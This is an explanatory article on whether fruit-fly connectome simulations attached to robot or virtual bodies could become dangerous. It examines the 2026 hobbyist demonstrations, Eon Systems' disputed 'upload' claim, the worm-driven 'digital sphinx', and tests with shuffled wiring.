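# Would a brain simulation attached to a robot body become dangerous?

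## What is a brain simulation with a body, and what is feared of it?

A brain simulation is a computer model of a nervous system, at any level of detail. With sensors for input and motors for output, it can control a body, either a physical machine or a video game character. Neuroscientists build such systems to study how nervous systems produce behaviour. They also became a hobby after 3 September 2026, when a consortium led by the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) published the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. Within two weeks, amateurs had connected simulations of it to several games, a walking machine and a drone. Some people who saw the results worried about what the simulated fly might be experiencing, and others worried about what its makers might be creating.

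### The fly demonstrations of September 2026

Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) presented the map, MaleCNS v1.0, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, published in *Cell*. The map covers the brain, the optic lobes and the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. An earlier preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons. Google's announcement, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), reports 125 million synaptic connections and describes the map as the largest to date by number of neurons.

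A team led from Harvard and Princeton had already published a map of a whole fly nervous system, with about 160,000 neurons, in June, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) had announced the male map eleven months before its release. The September craze was probably due in part to the software available by then. Arie Matsliah, a research scientist at Princeton, pointed out in a New York Times article, republished by Business Standard as *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), that the release coincided with a jump in the ability of AI coding tools to build a simulation from a few prompts.

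On 6 September, the software engineer Alex Wormuth posted a fly simulation playing the shooting game Doom, and the next day Jessica Paquette posted one playing Super Mario 64, according to the dates in La Nación's *Crearon la versión digital del cerebro de una mosca*. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) reported that the Doom character still failed to survive after thousands of rounds and that Mario kept jumping into a wall. Wormuth later had a simulated fly trade bitcoin, and other developers had theirs solve a Rubik's Cube or park a car. Mark Unthank, one of these developers, told the New York Times that the aim was to find "the dumbest thing we can make it do".

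People then began attaching the simulation to physical bodies. *Dal microscopio all'IA* (Grasso, 2026) reproduced a post from 13 September in which a developer who goes by Frank announced that "the fly brain escaped the computer". He had attached the simulation to a Strandbeest, a small machine that walks on mechanical legs. Two days later, *Мухе дали камеру и четыре мотора. Получился летающий нейроконтроллер* (Antipov, 2026) described a miniature drone from a hobbyist with the username SpikeCalls. A camera watches a person's hand. An open palm makes the drone climb, a fist makes it hold its height, and a lowered hand brings it down. SpikeCalls says that the simulated neurons set the thrust of the four propellers without a separate flight controller. Antipov noted that nobody had independently checked this.

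Reactions ran from amusement to pity. IFLScience's *YouTuber Uploads Digital Copy Of A Fly's Brain Into Minecraft* (2026) compared one project to episodes of the dystopian television series Black Mirror. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* reported that somebody felt sorry for the flies and built them a virtual heaven of flowering meadows and endless fruit trees. A Reddit user suggested that the hobbyists were torturing the virtual fly and building Roko's Basilisk, a hypothetical future superintelligence that punishes people who did not help to create it. Most of this concern is for the fly. The fear that a simulated animal might turn on its makers also assumes that the animal has experiences, and perhaps grievances, and adds that a body would let it act on them.

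In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a reply published on 14 September, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote that "we have not uploaded flies" and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He objected on technical grounds that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not carry a signal all the way from sensation through the fly's wiring to movement. The virtual fly in his title, which appears to play a rhythm game, was overtrained on a single track, so it made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the wiring, which in Mineault's view makes the wiring irrelevant. Matsliah similarly criticized builders for assuming the missing parts or substituting things that are not biological.

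These objections are strong reasons not to use the word "uploaded". They do less to settle whether anything in the machine has experiences, but we can judge the danger without knowing that, because a robot can injure someone whether or not it feels anything. The danger depends on which parts of a nervous system the simulation contains and what they can make the body do.

### From a wiring map to a running model

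A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It keeps a small voltage across its membrane, and inputs from other neurons push that voltage up or down. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse called a spike. The spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the contacts with other neurons, and triggers the release of a chemical that excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Some neurons release neuromodulators such as dopamine, which change how other neurons respond rather than only exciting or inhibiting them.

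A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. To make one, researchers stain nervous tissue with heavy metals and image it in very thin layers under an electron microscope. Software then traces each cell from layer to layer, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. Mineault describes the result as a matrix in which the entry $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. This matrix is static, and it lacks the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. Anyone who wants to simulate the neurons' activity has to get these from another source.

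Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took about the simplest route available. They worked from an earlier map of a fly brain, with 127,400 neurons, and gave every neuron the same electrical properties. Each one is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron: it sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when it passes a threshold. Two equations describe neuron $i$:

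$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T} \qquad\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Here $v_i$ is the neuron's voltage and $g_i$ is the input acting on it, in millivolts. The term $(v_i - V_{\text{rest}})$ is the leak, which pulls the voltage towards its resting value. When an upstream neuron fires, $g_i$ jumps by a fixed amount for each synapse between the two cells, up if the upstream neuron is excitatory and down if it is inhibitory. When $v_i$ reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to rest.

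| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage, $V_{\text{rest}}$ | −52 mV |
| Firing threshold | −45 mV |
| Membrane time constant, $T$ | 20 ms |
| Decay time of the input, $\tau$ | 5 ms |
| Jump in $g_i$ per synapse | 0.275 mV |
| Delay from a spike to its effect | 1.8 ms |
| Pause after firing | 2.2 ms |

How many synapses have to be active at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire? The voltage must rise by 7 mV, and 7 divided by 0.275 suggests 26 synapses. That is far too few, because the input fades four times faster than the membrane responds to it. If $n$ synapses are active at time zero, the solution of the two equations is

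$$v - V_{\text{rest}} = 0.275\,n \times \frac{\tau}{T-\tau}\left(e^{-t/T} - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

The rise in voltage peaks after about 9 ms, at roughly 16% of the size of the initial jump. One synapse lifts the voltage by about 0.043 mV at most, so about 162 synapses must act together to reach the threshold. If each upstream neuron makes ten synapses onto the cell, seventeen of those neurons must fire at once. Sustained input needs fewer synapses, and about 51 are enough to hold the average voltage at the threshold when the upstream neurons fire 100 times a second.

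Shiu and colleagues tuned only one number themselves, the jump per synapse. They chose it so that stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a motor neuron of the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ, at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. The other electrical values came from earlier modelling and measurement. *Fly Rig Anatomy*, a technical page discussed below, describes a hobbyist project that ran the new male map with the same parameters.

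The simplifications matter for any question about motives, because the model has no neuromodulation and no lasting internal state, such as hunger or arousal, that changes the response to the same stimulus. Shiu and colleagues treated neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory cells. They also set the resting activity of every neuron to zero, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In a living brain, inhibition can quieten neurons that are already firing or release other cells from suppression.

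### Once round the loop

A running brain simulation still has to be connected to a body. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a page by a builder who also used a fly simulation to drive a Strandbeest, gives enough detail to trace a signal from the simulation to the body and back. The builder made the measurements it reports.

The sensor is a webcam that delivers 30 images a second. The encoder, the rule that turns sensor readings into activity of simulated sensory neurons, splits each image into left-eye and right-eye views and computes how the picture is moving. Movement across the image becomes input to the fly's motion-detecting neurons. Expansion, a sign that something is approaching, becomes input to 311 neurons that respond to looming objects. The encoder skips the simulated light receptors and uses ordinary image-processing software in place of the fly's early vision, because in the builder's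 tests signals from those receptors died out a few stages later. In a living fly, the cells at those stages pass on smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, and a model made only of spiking neurons cannot reproduce that. The builder thinks the same loss of signal explains why the biological outputs of the Doom project stayed inactive when it received images, which fits Mineault's complaint.

Next, the simulated nervous system advances by 20 ms, in 200 steps of 0.1 ms each. A graphics card computes this in about 14 ms, fast enough to run in real time. The decoder, the rule that turns simulated neural activity into movements, counts the spikes of the motor neurons for the left and right legs and converts the counts into two motor speeds between −100 and 100, which make the machine walk. A gyroscope and the motors send back readings of its actual movement 100 times a second, and the encoder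 feeds these to the simulated neurons for balance and leg position. Then the cycle starts again.

In this arrangement, which engineers call a closed loop, the body's movements change what the simulated senses receive. Here only the motion sensors close the loop, since the machine's walking does not change the webcam's view. A person has also decided what the signals entering and leaving the simulated brain mean. Antipov makes the same point about the drone, where a human chose which neurons receive the picture of the hand and how their output becomes thrust.

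### Simulation and emulation

"Uploading" a fly implies a brain emulation, which is a simulation faithful enough to behave as the original brain would. Nobody has shown one for any animal with a brain. The distinction matters for danger because an emulation would have the animal's dispositions, including its tendency to attack, while a less faithful simulation has only those its builders managed to capture.

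Watching how the body moves is a poor way to tell whether the copied wiring or an added trained network produces the movement. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) joined a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor activity into leg movements. The simulated body walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the gait could not have come from the worm's wiring.

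Size is one obstacle to emulation. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and the male fruit fly has 166,691. Small mammals such as mice have tens of millions, according to Infobae, and humans are usually said to have 86 billion, about half a million times as many as the fly. Januszewski and Jain say that mapping a human brain is not yet possible, so claims about simulated human brains rest more on argument than on experiment. The worm has been hard to emulate too, despite its small size. Researchers mapped its 302 neurons decades ago, but Shiu and colleagues cite recent recordings from living worms in which the wiring alone predicted the spread of activity poorly. Part of the reason seems to be chemical signals that travel outside the synapses, which a connectome does not show.

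### Three meanings of "dangerous"

People who ask whether such a machine could become dangerous may mean any of three things, and each would require something different of the simulation.

A brain simulation with a body can cause harm without having any aim. A drone that misreads a hand can fly into a face, whether its controller came from a fly, a worm or a random number generator. This risk depends on the body's speed, weight and power, the errors of the encoder and decoder, and whatever cuts the motors when something goes wrong. The Strandbeest in *Fly Rig Anatomy* stops if it receives no command for half a second, which protects against a lost connection but not against a wrong command.

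Copying an animal's attack behaviour requires much more. The map must include the circuits the animal uses to attack. The male fly map is a plausible candidate because Januszewski and Jain expect comparisons of male and female maps to help explain aggression. The model must then run those circuits correctly, including any internal states and neuromodulators that decide when the animal fights, which is where the standard model is weakest. The encoder must supply the right trigger, such as the sight or smell of a rival. Finally, the decoder must turn the resulting activity into movements that do damage in the new body. In a Strandbeest, the activity that makes a fly lunge at a rival may only change the walking speed.

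Planned harm is the meaning closest to "turning on its makers". It requires goal-directed action, in which the agent acts based on what result it expects and how much it currently values that result. It also requires an intention, which is a commitment to a future action or result that guides planning and lasts until the agent carries it out or drops it. The simulation would need to represent its makers, predict what would hurt them, favour that outcome, and retain the plan while doing other things.

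In the model of Shiu and colleagues, a single neuron loses nearly all trace of an input within about a tenth of a second, and the connections never change. To hold a trace for longer, the model would need activity that circulates among many neurons, or a learning rule that a builder adds, as Wormuth did when he made damage in Doom stimulate two dopamine neurons. Lasting activity is not hard to produce. In the Strandbeest's simulation, a loop of about 410 neurons in the smell and memory centres switches on at almost any stimulus, fires about 400 times a second and never switches off. The builder reports this as a fault, which arises because model neurons of this kind do not become less responsive as they keep firing. To count as an intention, lasting activity would also have to represent a future result and steer the body towards it.

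## When a simulated brain moves a body, what does the moving?

A copied brain can contribute to harm only to the extent that it controls the body, and a video rarely shows how much it controls. The decoder may determine much of the movement, and so may a stand-in, an engineered controller that does a job the simulated nervous system does not do, such as coordinating the legs. The Strandbeest has a mechanical stand-in, because its linkages turn a motor's rotation into steps no matter what sets the motor's speed. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, used software stand-ins for the virtual fly it presented in March 2026, and has described them in enough detail to distinguish their role from the brain model's.

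### What Eon claimed

Eon's video shows a fly walking round a sandpit in search of banana. It stops to clean itself, then walks on and eats. Next to it, dots in the shape of a fly's brain light up. Alex Wissner-Gross, a cofounder, presented this as the first whole-brain emulation in a body to produce several behaviours. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* repeated the claim without outside assessment. On 8 March the chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further and posted that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly.

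The company also cited accuracy figures that are hard to interpret. Futurism took a 95% figure to mean how well the 2024 brain model predicted movement, while Gizmodo took it to mean how well the simulated neurons' firing matched that of real ones. Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy". Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, complained in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that Eon still had not explained that number after publishing its methods.

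Eon Systems published those methods on 10 March in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post that is much more careful than the announcements.

| First public claims | Eon's technical post |
|---|---|
| "We've uploaded a fruit fly" | An integration of published components, useful for research and demonstration |
| Behaviours "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" | A few neurons steer controllers that already produce the movements |
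| "What you are seeing is not an animation" | The activity in the visual system is "decorative" and hardly affects behaviour |
| A "whole-brain emulation" | Internal state, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing |

### From a grain of sugar to a step

The demonstration uses the brain model by Shiu and colleagues, with all the simplifications described earlier. Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics model with 87 joints that Swiss researchers built from X-ray scans of a real fly.

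A cycle begins with an event in the virtual world. If a leg or the proboscis touches sugar, the encoder activates taste neurons that would respond in a living fly. Virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae. Eon Systems then calculates the brain model's response, turns it into commands, and lets the body move for 15 ms before the next exchange. Eon acknowledges that this rate, about 67 exchanges a second, may be too slow for some behaviours.

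The decoder reads mainly descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Activity in a type labelled oDN1 sets the forward speed, and activity in DNa01 and DNa02 sets the turning. Antennal descending neurons start grooming. For feeding, the decoder reads MN9, a motor neuron of the proboscis. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon cites experiments in which activating one command-like neuron recruited many others, so a living fly does not control each behaviour through a single dedicated neuron.

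A single number for speed doesn't specify how six legs should bend, so a separate walking controller works that out. Eon adapted one that came with NeuroMechFly and had acquired a fly's gait through imitation learning, which adjusts a controller until its movements match those of a real animal. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay in the newsletter Preserving Hope, points out that about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this work in a living fly. Eon's fly has none of them. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist at Harvard, told The Transmitter that connectomes of this earlier generation were "kind of a brain in a vat". Eon compares its readout to the steering wheel, accelerator and brake of a car, which let you predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. That is a fair comparison, but the engine here is the walking controller, which did not come from the scanned brain.

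Eon also had to set some values by hand, such as how strongly dust should stimulate the antennal neurons and how sharply the body should turn at a given firing rate of DNa02. It calls the choice of these values somewhat arbitrary.

For vision, Eon passes the virtual eyes' view through a second published model, a network of the fly's visual system already trained on a visual task, and copies the predicted activity into the brain model. The company describes this activity as decorative. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, it also supplies the lights in the video. Viewers see a brain flickering beside a walking fly and naturally connect the two, but the flickering activity has little influence on the walking.

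The copied wiring does link taste neurons to feeding neurons and antennal neurons to grooming neurons, and nobody at Eon wrote those links. But the demonstration gives no way to judge how well the wiring works. The Preserving Hope essay suggests replacing the whole brain model with a short script that grooms if there is dust, feeds if there is sugar, and otherwise walks forward. The result would look much the same. Carboncopies Foundation, which works towards brain emulation and has no reason to belittle the demonstration, adds that the scene may be so simple that only one action fits at any moment. The controllers also smooth out badly timed signals, so a noisy command still produces a tidy step.

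Eon's fly steers towards food, and Eon describes this foraging as a "goal-directed behavior", but the video gives no reason to think that the fly represents the food or wants it. The Carboncopies article compares the fly with a Braitenberg vehicle, a toy that moves towards a signal. Such a vehicle can reach a lamp because its light sensors drive its wheels, without representing the lamp or expecting anything from it.

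The interface also limits what the fly could do to anyone. When Shiu's model runs without a body, activating neurons that detect looming objects excites neurons that trigger escape. Eon had not yet built escape into the body, so the fly in the video could not have fled from a threat. It could not have attacked either, because its body could only walk, turn, groom and feed.

### The quarrel over "upload"

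Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who advises Eon privately, said he had told the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes him complaining that Eon had ignored the advice.

Andregg stood by the claim when The Verge put the criticism to him. He said that uploading comes in levels, that Eon had never promised a perfect replica, and that he and his collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense". The Preserving Hope essay objects that if a model with some real wiring counts as a partial upload, then Shiu's model was one before Eon added a body, and so is every other model that uses anatomical data. The essay would reserve "upload" for a copy that does everything the original fly could do, including in situations nobody had tested.

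That seems the more useful definition, since Andregg's doesn't help predict what a particular "upload" will do. There is also no original fly to check Eon's copy against, because, as The Verge points out, the parts come from several animals. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, would drop the phrase "uploaded animal" because even a perfect copy of a brain leaves out the rest of the animal.

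Shiu himself withdrew most of the claim, telling The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. "Embodied model" fits better, because a digital twin should represent a particular original. Shiu added that the company had partly intended to show that the field was exciting and no longer science fiction.

Outside researchers cannot settle the remaining disputes by inspecting the system. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that Eon had published the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, which was the new part. The training method is also unclear, because The Transmitter reported that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the pieces, whereas Eon's post mentions imitation learning and values chosen by hand.

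### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington group led by Tuthill and Bing Wen Brunton released its worm-driven fly, the "digital sphinx". Tuthill and Brunton had known of Eon's project for some time, because the company had approached them about a collaboration that never happened. They started on the sphinx in December 2025 and hurried to finish it when the video came out.

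The fly body sends sensory signals into the worm's wiring, and the decoder sends commands back to the legs. These commands are useless at first, but deep reinforcement learning improves them by trial and error. Each attempt is scored on how closely the body's movement matches recordings of real flies walking, and the training algorithm adjusts the decoder to raise the score. The worm's wiring stays the same throughout. After enough rounds, the body walks convincingly.

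Walking is an easy target for a decoder because it is rhythmic. Suppose that a leg joint should swing as $a\sin(\omega t+\varphi)$, where $\omega$ sets the stepping rhythm and $\varphi$ is the moment in the cycle at which this leg moves. Then

$$a\sin(\omega t+\varphi) = (a\cos\varphi)\,\sin\omega t + (a\sin\varphi)\,\cos\omega t$$

A decoder can build the movement of any leg from two signals with the right rhythm, a quarter of a cycle apart, using only two weights for each joint. Walking flies alternate between two groups of three legs, so the second group can use the same weights with the opposite sign. The sphinx's decoder is more complicated and receives messier signals, but it has many more of them to combine.

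The preprint suggests that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm. Engineers have long used this technique, called reservoir computing, in which a fixed network mixes its inputs into many different signals and training only has to find a useful combination of them. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons offer enough variety to make fly legs move in a reasonable way. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at Janelia, said much the same of Eon's fly. Any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to NeuroMechFly in the same way, and Eon had not published enough to show that its model was better than a random network.

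Turaga's point is convincing for the walking but less obviously true of the choice between behaviours. There is no particular reason to expect a random network to activate the grooming neurons when dust lands on the antennae, unless somebody trains it to. Running Eon's fly with shuffled wiring would test this, but Eon reports no such run in its post.

The sphinx shows that a realistic gait is no evidence for the wiring behind it. It does not show that Eon's fly works the same way, because Brunton's team didn't know Eon's task and training method and had to choose its own. It also does not show that the worm's wiring contributed nothing. The journal eLife published the preprint with three reviews, and the reviewers approved of the warning but wanted better evidence for it. One asked the team to run the comparison it had only described, by replacing the worm's connectome with a random network,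 a shuffled connectome or some other simple system. The same reviewer wanted a mathematical description of the task, because a short stretch of behaviour may be easy for any network to reproduce.

The other two reviewers doubted that the result was as meaningless as the team implied. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the decoder may have picked up a real rhythm from the worm's circuits and passed it on to the legs. If so, the worm's wiring would be doing a small part of what it evolved to do. One of them also expected that the result would be harder to repeat with non-rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight. The same reviewer asked how the team would have recognized a meaningless model if it had used a fly's brain instead of a worm's. The public fly demonstrations raise the same problem, and their viewers have much less information than the reviewers did.

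### Training through a connectome

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made the reviewer's comparison in a different system. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, they used the wiring of a whole fly brain as the architecture of a trained controller, then trained other networks in the same way.

Shiu's model runs the connectome more or less as read, with only one number tuned to behaviour. In the controller of Jin and colleagues, the wiring determines only which neurons can influence which others, how strongly, and in which direction. Training determines what the neurons do with those influences. At each step,

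$$M_t = W H_t \qquad\qquad H_{t+1}[v] = f_\psi\big(M_t[v],\, \eta_v\big)$$

The table $H_t$ describes each neuron's current state with 32 numbers. The matrix $W$ contains the synapse counts, positive for excitatory connections and negative for inhibitory ones, so $M_t[v]$ is the total input to neuron $v$. The function $f_\psi$, a small artificial network that all the neurons share, computes the neuron's next state from that input and from $\eta_v$, a set of numbers specific to that neuron. Training adjusts $f_\psi$, every $\eta_v$, the encoder and the decoder, but not $W$. The simulated neurons do not spike, and their states need not correspond to anything measurable in a fly.

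The new controller first learned to copy the commands of an ordinary artificial network that could already walk like a fly. Reinforcement learning then refined it. For walking, the controller receives 1,253 numbers at each step, and 455 of them describe the path and posture the body should follow, so it never has to select a route. For flying, a built-in pattern generator supplies the basic wingbeat and the controller only corrects it.

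Jin and colleagues compared this controller with three others. The first used a rewired connectome, with the connections shuffled but each neuron keeping the same number of incoming and outgoing connections. The second used a completely random graph of the same size. The third was a conventional network with no biological wiring and more adjustable parameters than the connectome controller. They also trained a version in which all the fly's connections had equal strength and none was marked as excitatory or inhibitory. The table gives the average error in the body's orientation, in degrees. The sharpest turn, at 7 radians per second, is slightly more than one full rotation per second.

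| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at 4 rad/s | Turning at 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired connectome, all connections equal | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random graph, all connections equal | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
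| Conventional network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The fly's wiring gave the smallest errors and learned faster than the alternatives. Jin and colleagues conclude that this specific wiring makes the walking stable and accurate. But the rewired network had neither synapse counts nor signs, so it is fairer to compare it with the second row, where the fly's wiring lacks them too. At the sharpest turn, the advantage over the rewired network is then 2.6 degrees instead of about 5.3. Also removing the settings specific to each neuron raises the error to 13.23 degrees, which is hardly better than the rewired network. With synapse counts and signs in place, removing those settings raises the error much less, to 9.17 degrees.

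So the fly's wiring helps, partly through the strength and sign of its connections. But the rewired network can also walk. It strays by a few more degrees and does not fail badly even at the sharpest turn, and the conventional network, which has none of the fly's wiring, does about equally well. Only the random graph fails badly, and only at the sharpest turn. In this system the ability to walk comes from training, and the fly's wiring makes it easier to learn.

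Jin and colleagues also trained a conventional layered network made of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the type in Shiu's model, and it never produced a stable gait. They take this as evidence that realistic neurons cannot make up for missing wiring. But the conventional network without spikes had no fly wiring either, and it walked well. A more likely explanation is that spiking networks are hard to train.

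### What to ask about the next video

Suppose someone posts a video of a robot with a simulated fly brain lunging at its owner's hand. The first thing to find out is what the builder trained and how the training was scored. If the score rewarded reaching the hand, the lunge came from the builder's choice of score, and a network not modeled on an animal's brain would probably have learned to lunge too. The danger would then be a badly chosen reward, an ordinary problem that engineers can examine without neuroscience.

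The robot's behavior can also depend on rules the builder wrote by hand. For example, a rule that converts activity in the looming detectors into full forward speed would make the robot charge at whatever approaches it, although the same activity would normally make a fly escape. Someone with access to the code can find such a rule in minutes, but people who see only the video may well interpret the charge as anger.

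If the robot still lunges after the builder shuffles the simulated brain's wiring, the lunge does not depend on the fly's particular connections. When the system includes a trained decoder, a fair test requires training again from scratch on the shuffled copy, as Jin and colleagues did. Otherwise, a decoder fitted to the original wiring will usually fail, which shows only that the two parts had adapted to each other. For a simulation that runs the connectome as read, with nothing trained, shuffling the wiring and running it again is enough, although the outcome depends on how much of the original structure the shuffled copy keeps.

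## How much behaviour does the wiring produce untrained?

Jin and colleagues found that, after training, a network with shuffled connections controlled walking almost as well as one with the fly's own connections. Shuffling usually does far more damage when the network is untrained. Even in an untrained network, though, a response that disappears when researchers shuffle the connections may come mostly from a hand-written rule.

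### Feeding, grooming and the "91%"

Shiu and colleagues used their 2024 model to study feeding and antennal grooming. They had tuned its one free constant so that sugar would activate MN9, the proboscis motor neuron that Eon's decoder also reads. The sugar response alone is therefore weak evidence that the wiring produces the behaviour, but a test with shuffled connection strengths makes the case stronger. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second activated MN9 in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 simulations with the shuffled ones.

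The model also made predictions that nobody had tuned it to make. In flies, taste neurons labelled Ir94e respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that their activity attracts the fly. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9 but could not silence it when the sugar signal was strong. The team then used light to activate the same neurons in living flies. As predicted, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water but still extended it to strong sugar water.

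A grooming experiment gave a similar result. aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming, receives 103 synapses from one group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae and 78 from another. The model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings from flies matched this prediction. The difference in synapse counts looks too small to explain the result. In the simulation, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, so the prediction came from following the signal through the circuit.

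Andregg's "91% behavior accuracy" almost certainly comes from this work. Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the model's predictions in experiments, and 91% were correct. Typical predictions were that activating one type of neuron would make the fly extend its proboscis, or that silencing another would make it ignore water.

Most of the 164 came from a single screen of 106 cell types. The model predicted that 11 of them would activate MN9, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106, or 95%, which is probably the source of the other figure people quote. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* reposted Eon's version, that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy".

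Only 14 of the 106 cell types in the screen made the flies extend the proboscis, so predicting "no" every time would have been 87% accurate. The 2024 model found 10 of the 14, which is a good result for a simulation with one tuned number, but its 95% accuracy makes the result sound better than it was. Outside the screen, 84% of the predictions held. None of these percentages measures how closely a simulated fly's behaviour matches a real fly's from moment to moment, because the model had no body.

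### Fifteen pathways

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same neuron model to BANC, a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. The simulation has 172,433 neurons and keeps every parameter at its published value, including the constant that Shiu's team had tuned. Because the map includes the nerve cord, a signal can travel from a sensory neuron to a leg motor neuron within the wiring of one animal.

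Before giving the simulation a body, the team tested 15 pathways whose function earlier experiments on flies had established. For each pathway, they stimulated one group of neurons and recorded an identified target. They then repeated the run on a null network that kept each neuron's number of connections and their signs but shuffled its partners. A pathway passed if the target responded, shuffling removed the response, and the response met a criterion the team had written down beforehand.

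Seven pathways passed. Sugar drove MN9, and bitter taste suppressed that response. Two combinations of looming detectors drove the giant fibre, a neuron whose spike triggers the fly's escape jump. A grooming command drove the front legs. Two steering signals, from the neurons DNa02 and PFL3, drove the legs on one side more than the other.

Counting the two steering tests as passes is generous. In a living fly, DNa02 shortens the strides of the legs on the side where it is active, so the fly turns towards that side. In the silent model, DNa02 instead increased the drive to those legs, which would turn the simulated body the wrong way. DNa02 had nothing to suppress because every neuron in the model rests at zero. When the team gave all the neurons a weak random input, the suppression appeared but narrowly missed the threshold they had set.

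Four more pathways worked only under special conditions, and four failed. Minnick and colleagues found that every pathway onto an identified neuron worked at some level of stimulation if it supplied at least about 2% of that neuron's input synapses. Those that supplied 0.03% or less did not work.

This rule is useful but probably not general. In the model's equations, only the number of active synapses matters, and a target's silent inputs have no effect. So there is no reason for the 2% to hold for neurons with many more or many fewer inputs than those tested. Minnick and colleagues describe the rule as a result of this model with its published settings.

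The giant fibre makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the jump muscle's motor neurons, eight on one side and five on the other. That is far fewer than the 162 or so that must act together to make a model neuron fire from rest. In the living fly, the two cells are also connected by an electrical junction, which a connectome of chemical synapses omits. When the team added a connection worth 104 synapses on each side by hand, the motor neuron began to respond. At 208, it fired once for each giant fibre spike.

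### What a body gets from the wiring

A month later, Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, tested two connectomes more broadly. An engineer at the University of Groningen, he ran the female map and the male MaleCNS map, each with about 160,000 neurons, in simulated bodies for walking and flight. He trained no decoder between the motor neurons and the joints. He labelled any stand-ins he added and could switch them off. However, he lowered the synaptic strength from 0.275 to 0.18 mV for the male map, which records about three times as many synapses, to keep its activity selective.

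His null networks differ in how much of the real wiring they preserve, so comparing them can show which aspect of the wiring a response depends on. The table gives MN9's firing rate in the male map when sugar-sensing neurons fire 200 times a second.

| Network | What it keeps from the real wiring | MN9 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Everything | 51 Hz |
| R0 | Each connection's source and synapse count | Silent |
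| R1 | Also the broad class of the target, such as interneurons of the left nerve cord | Silent |
| R2 | Also the cell type of the target | 51 to 54 Hz |
| W | Every connection, with each neuron's synapse counts shuffled among its outputs | 0 to 4 Hz |

Feeding therefore depends on which cell types connect to which and how strongly, but not on which individual cells within a type are partners. For the legs, Muñoz Arias used a fifth kind of null network, R2seg, which also keeps each leg's circuits in their own segment. He usually ran only five shuffled copies at each level. Even if the real network were no different from the copies, it would have the highest or lowest of the six values one time in three, so he treats a single such result only as an indication.

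The most robust bodily response was a resistance reflex. When an outside force bends a leg joint, sensors in the leg activate motor neurons that make the leg push back. With the motors on, the late part of the joint's movement was 73% as large as with them off in the male map, and 88% as large in the female map. Muñoz Arias then replaced the muscles with other actuators, including springs, more realistic muscles and geared electric motors, in 20 settings for each map. The reflex persisted in all 20 settings for the male map and 19 for the female map. A robot built this way would push back if somebody bent its leg, and an onlooker might mistake the reflex for defiance.

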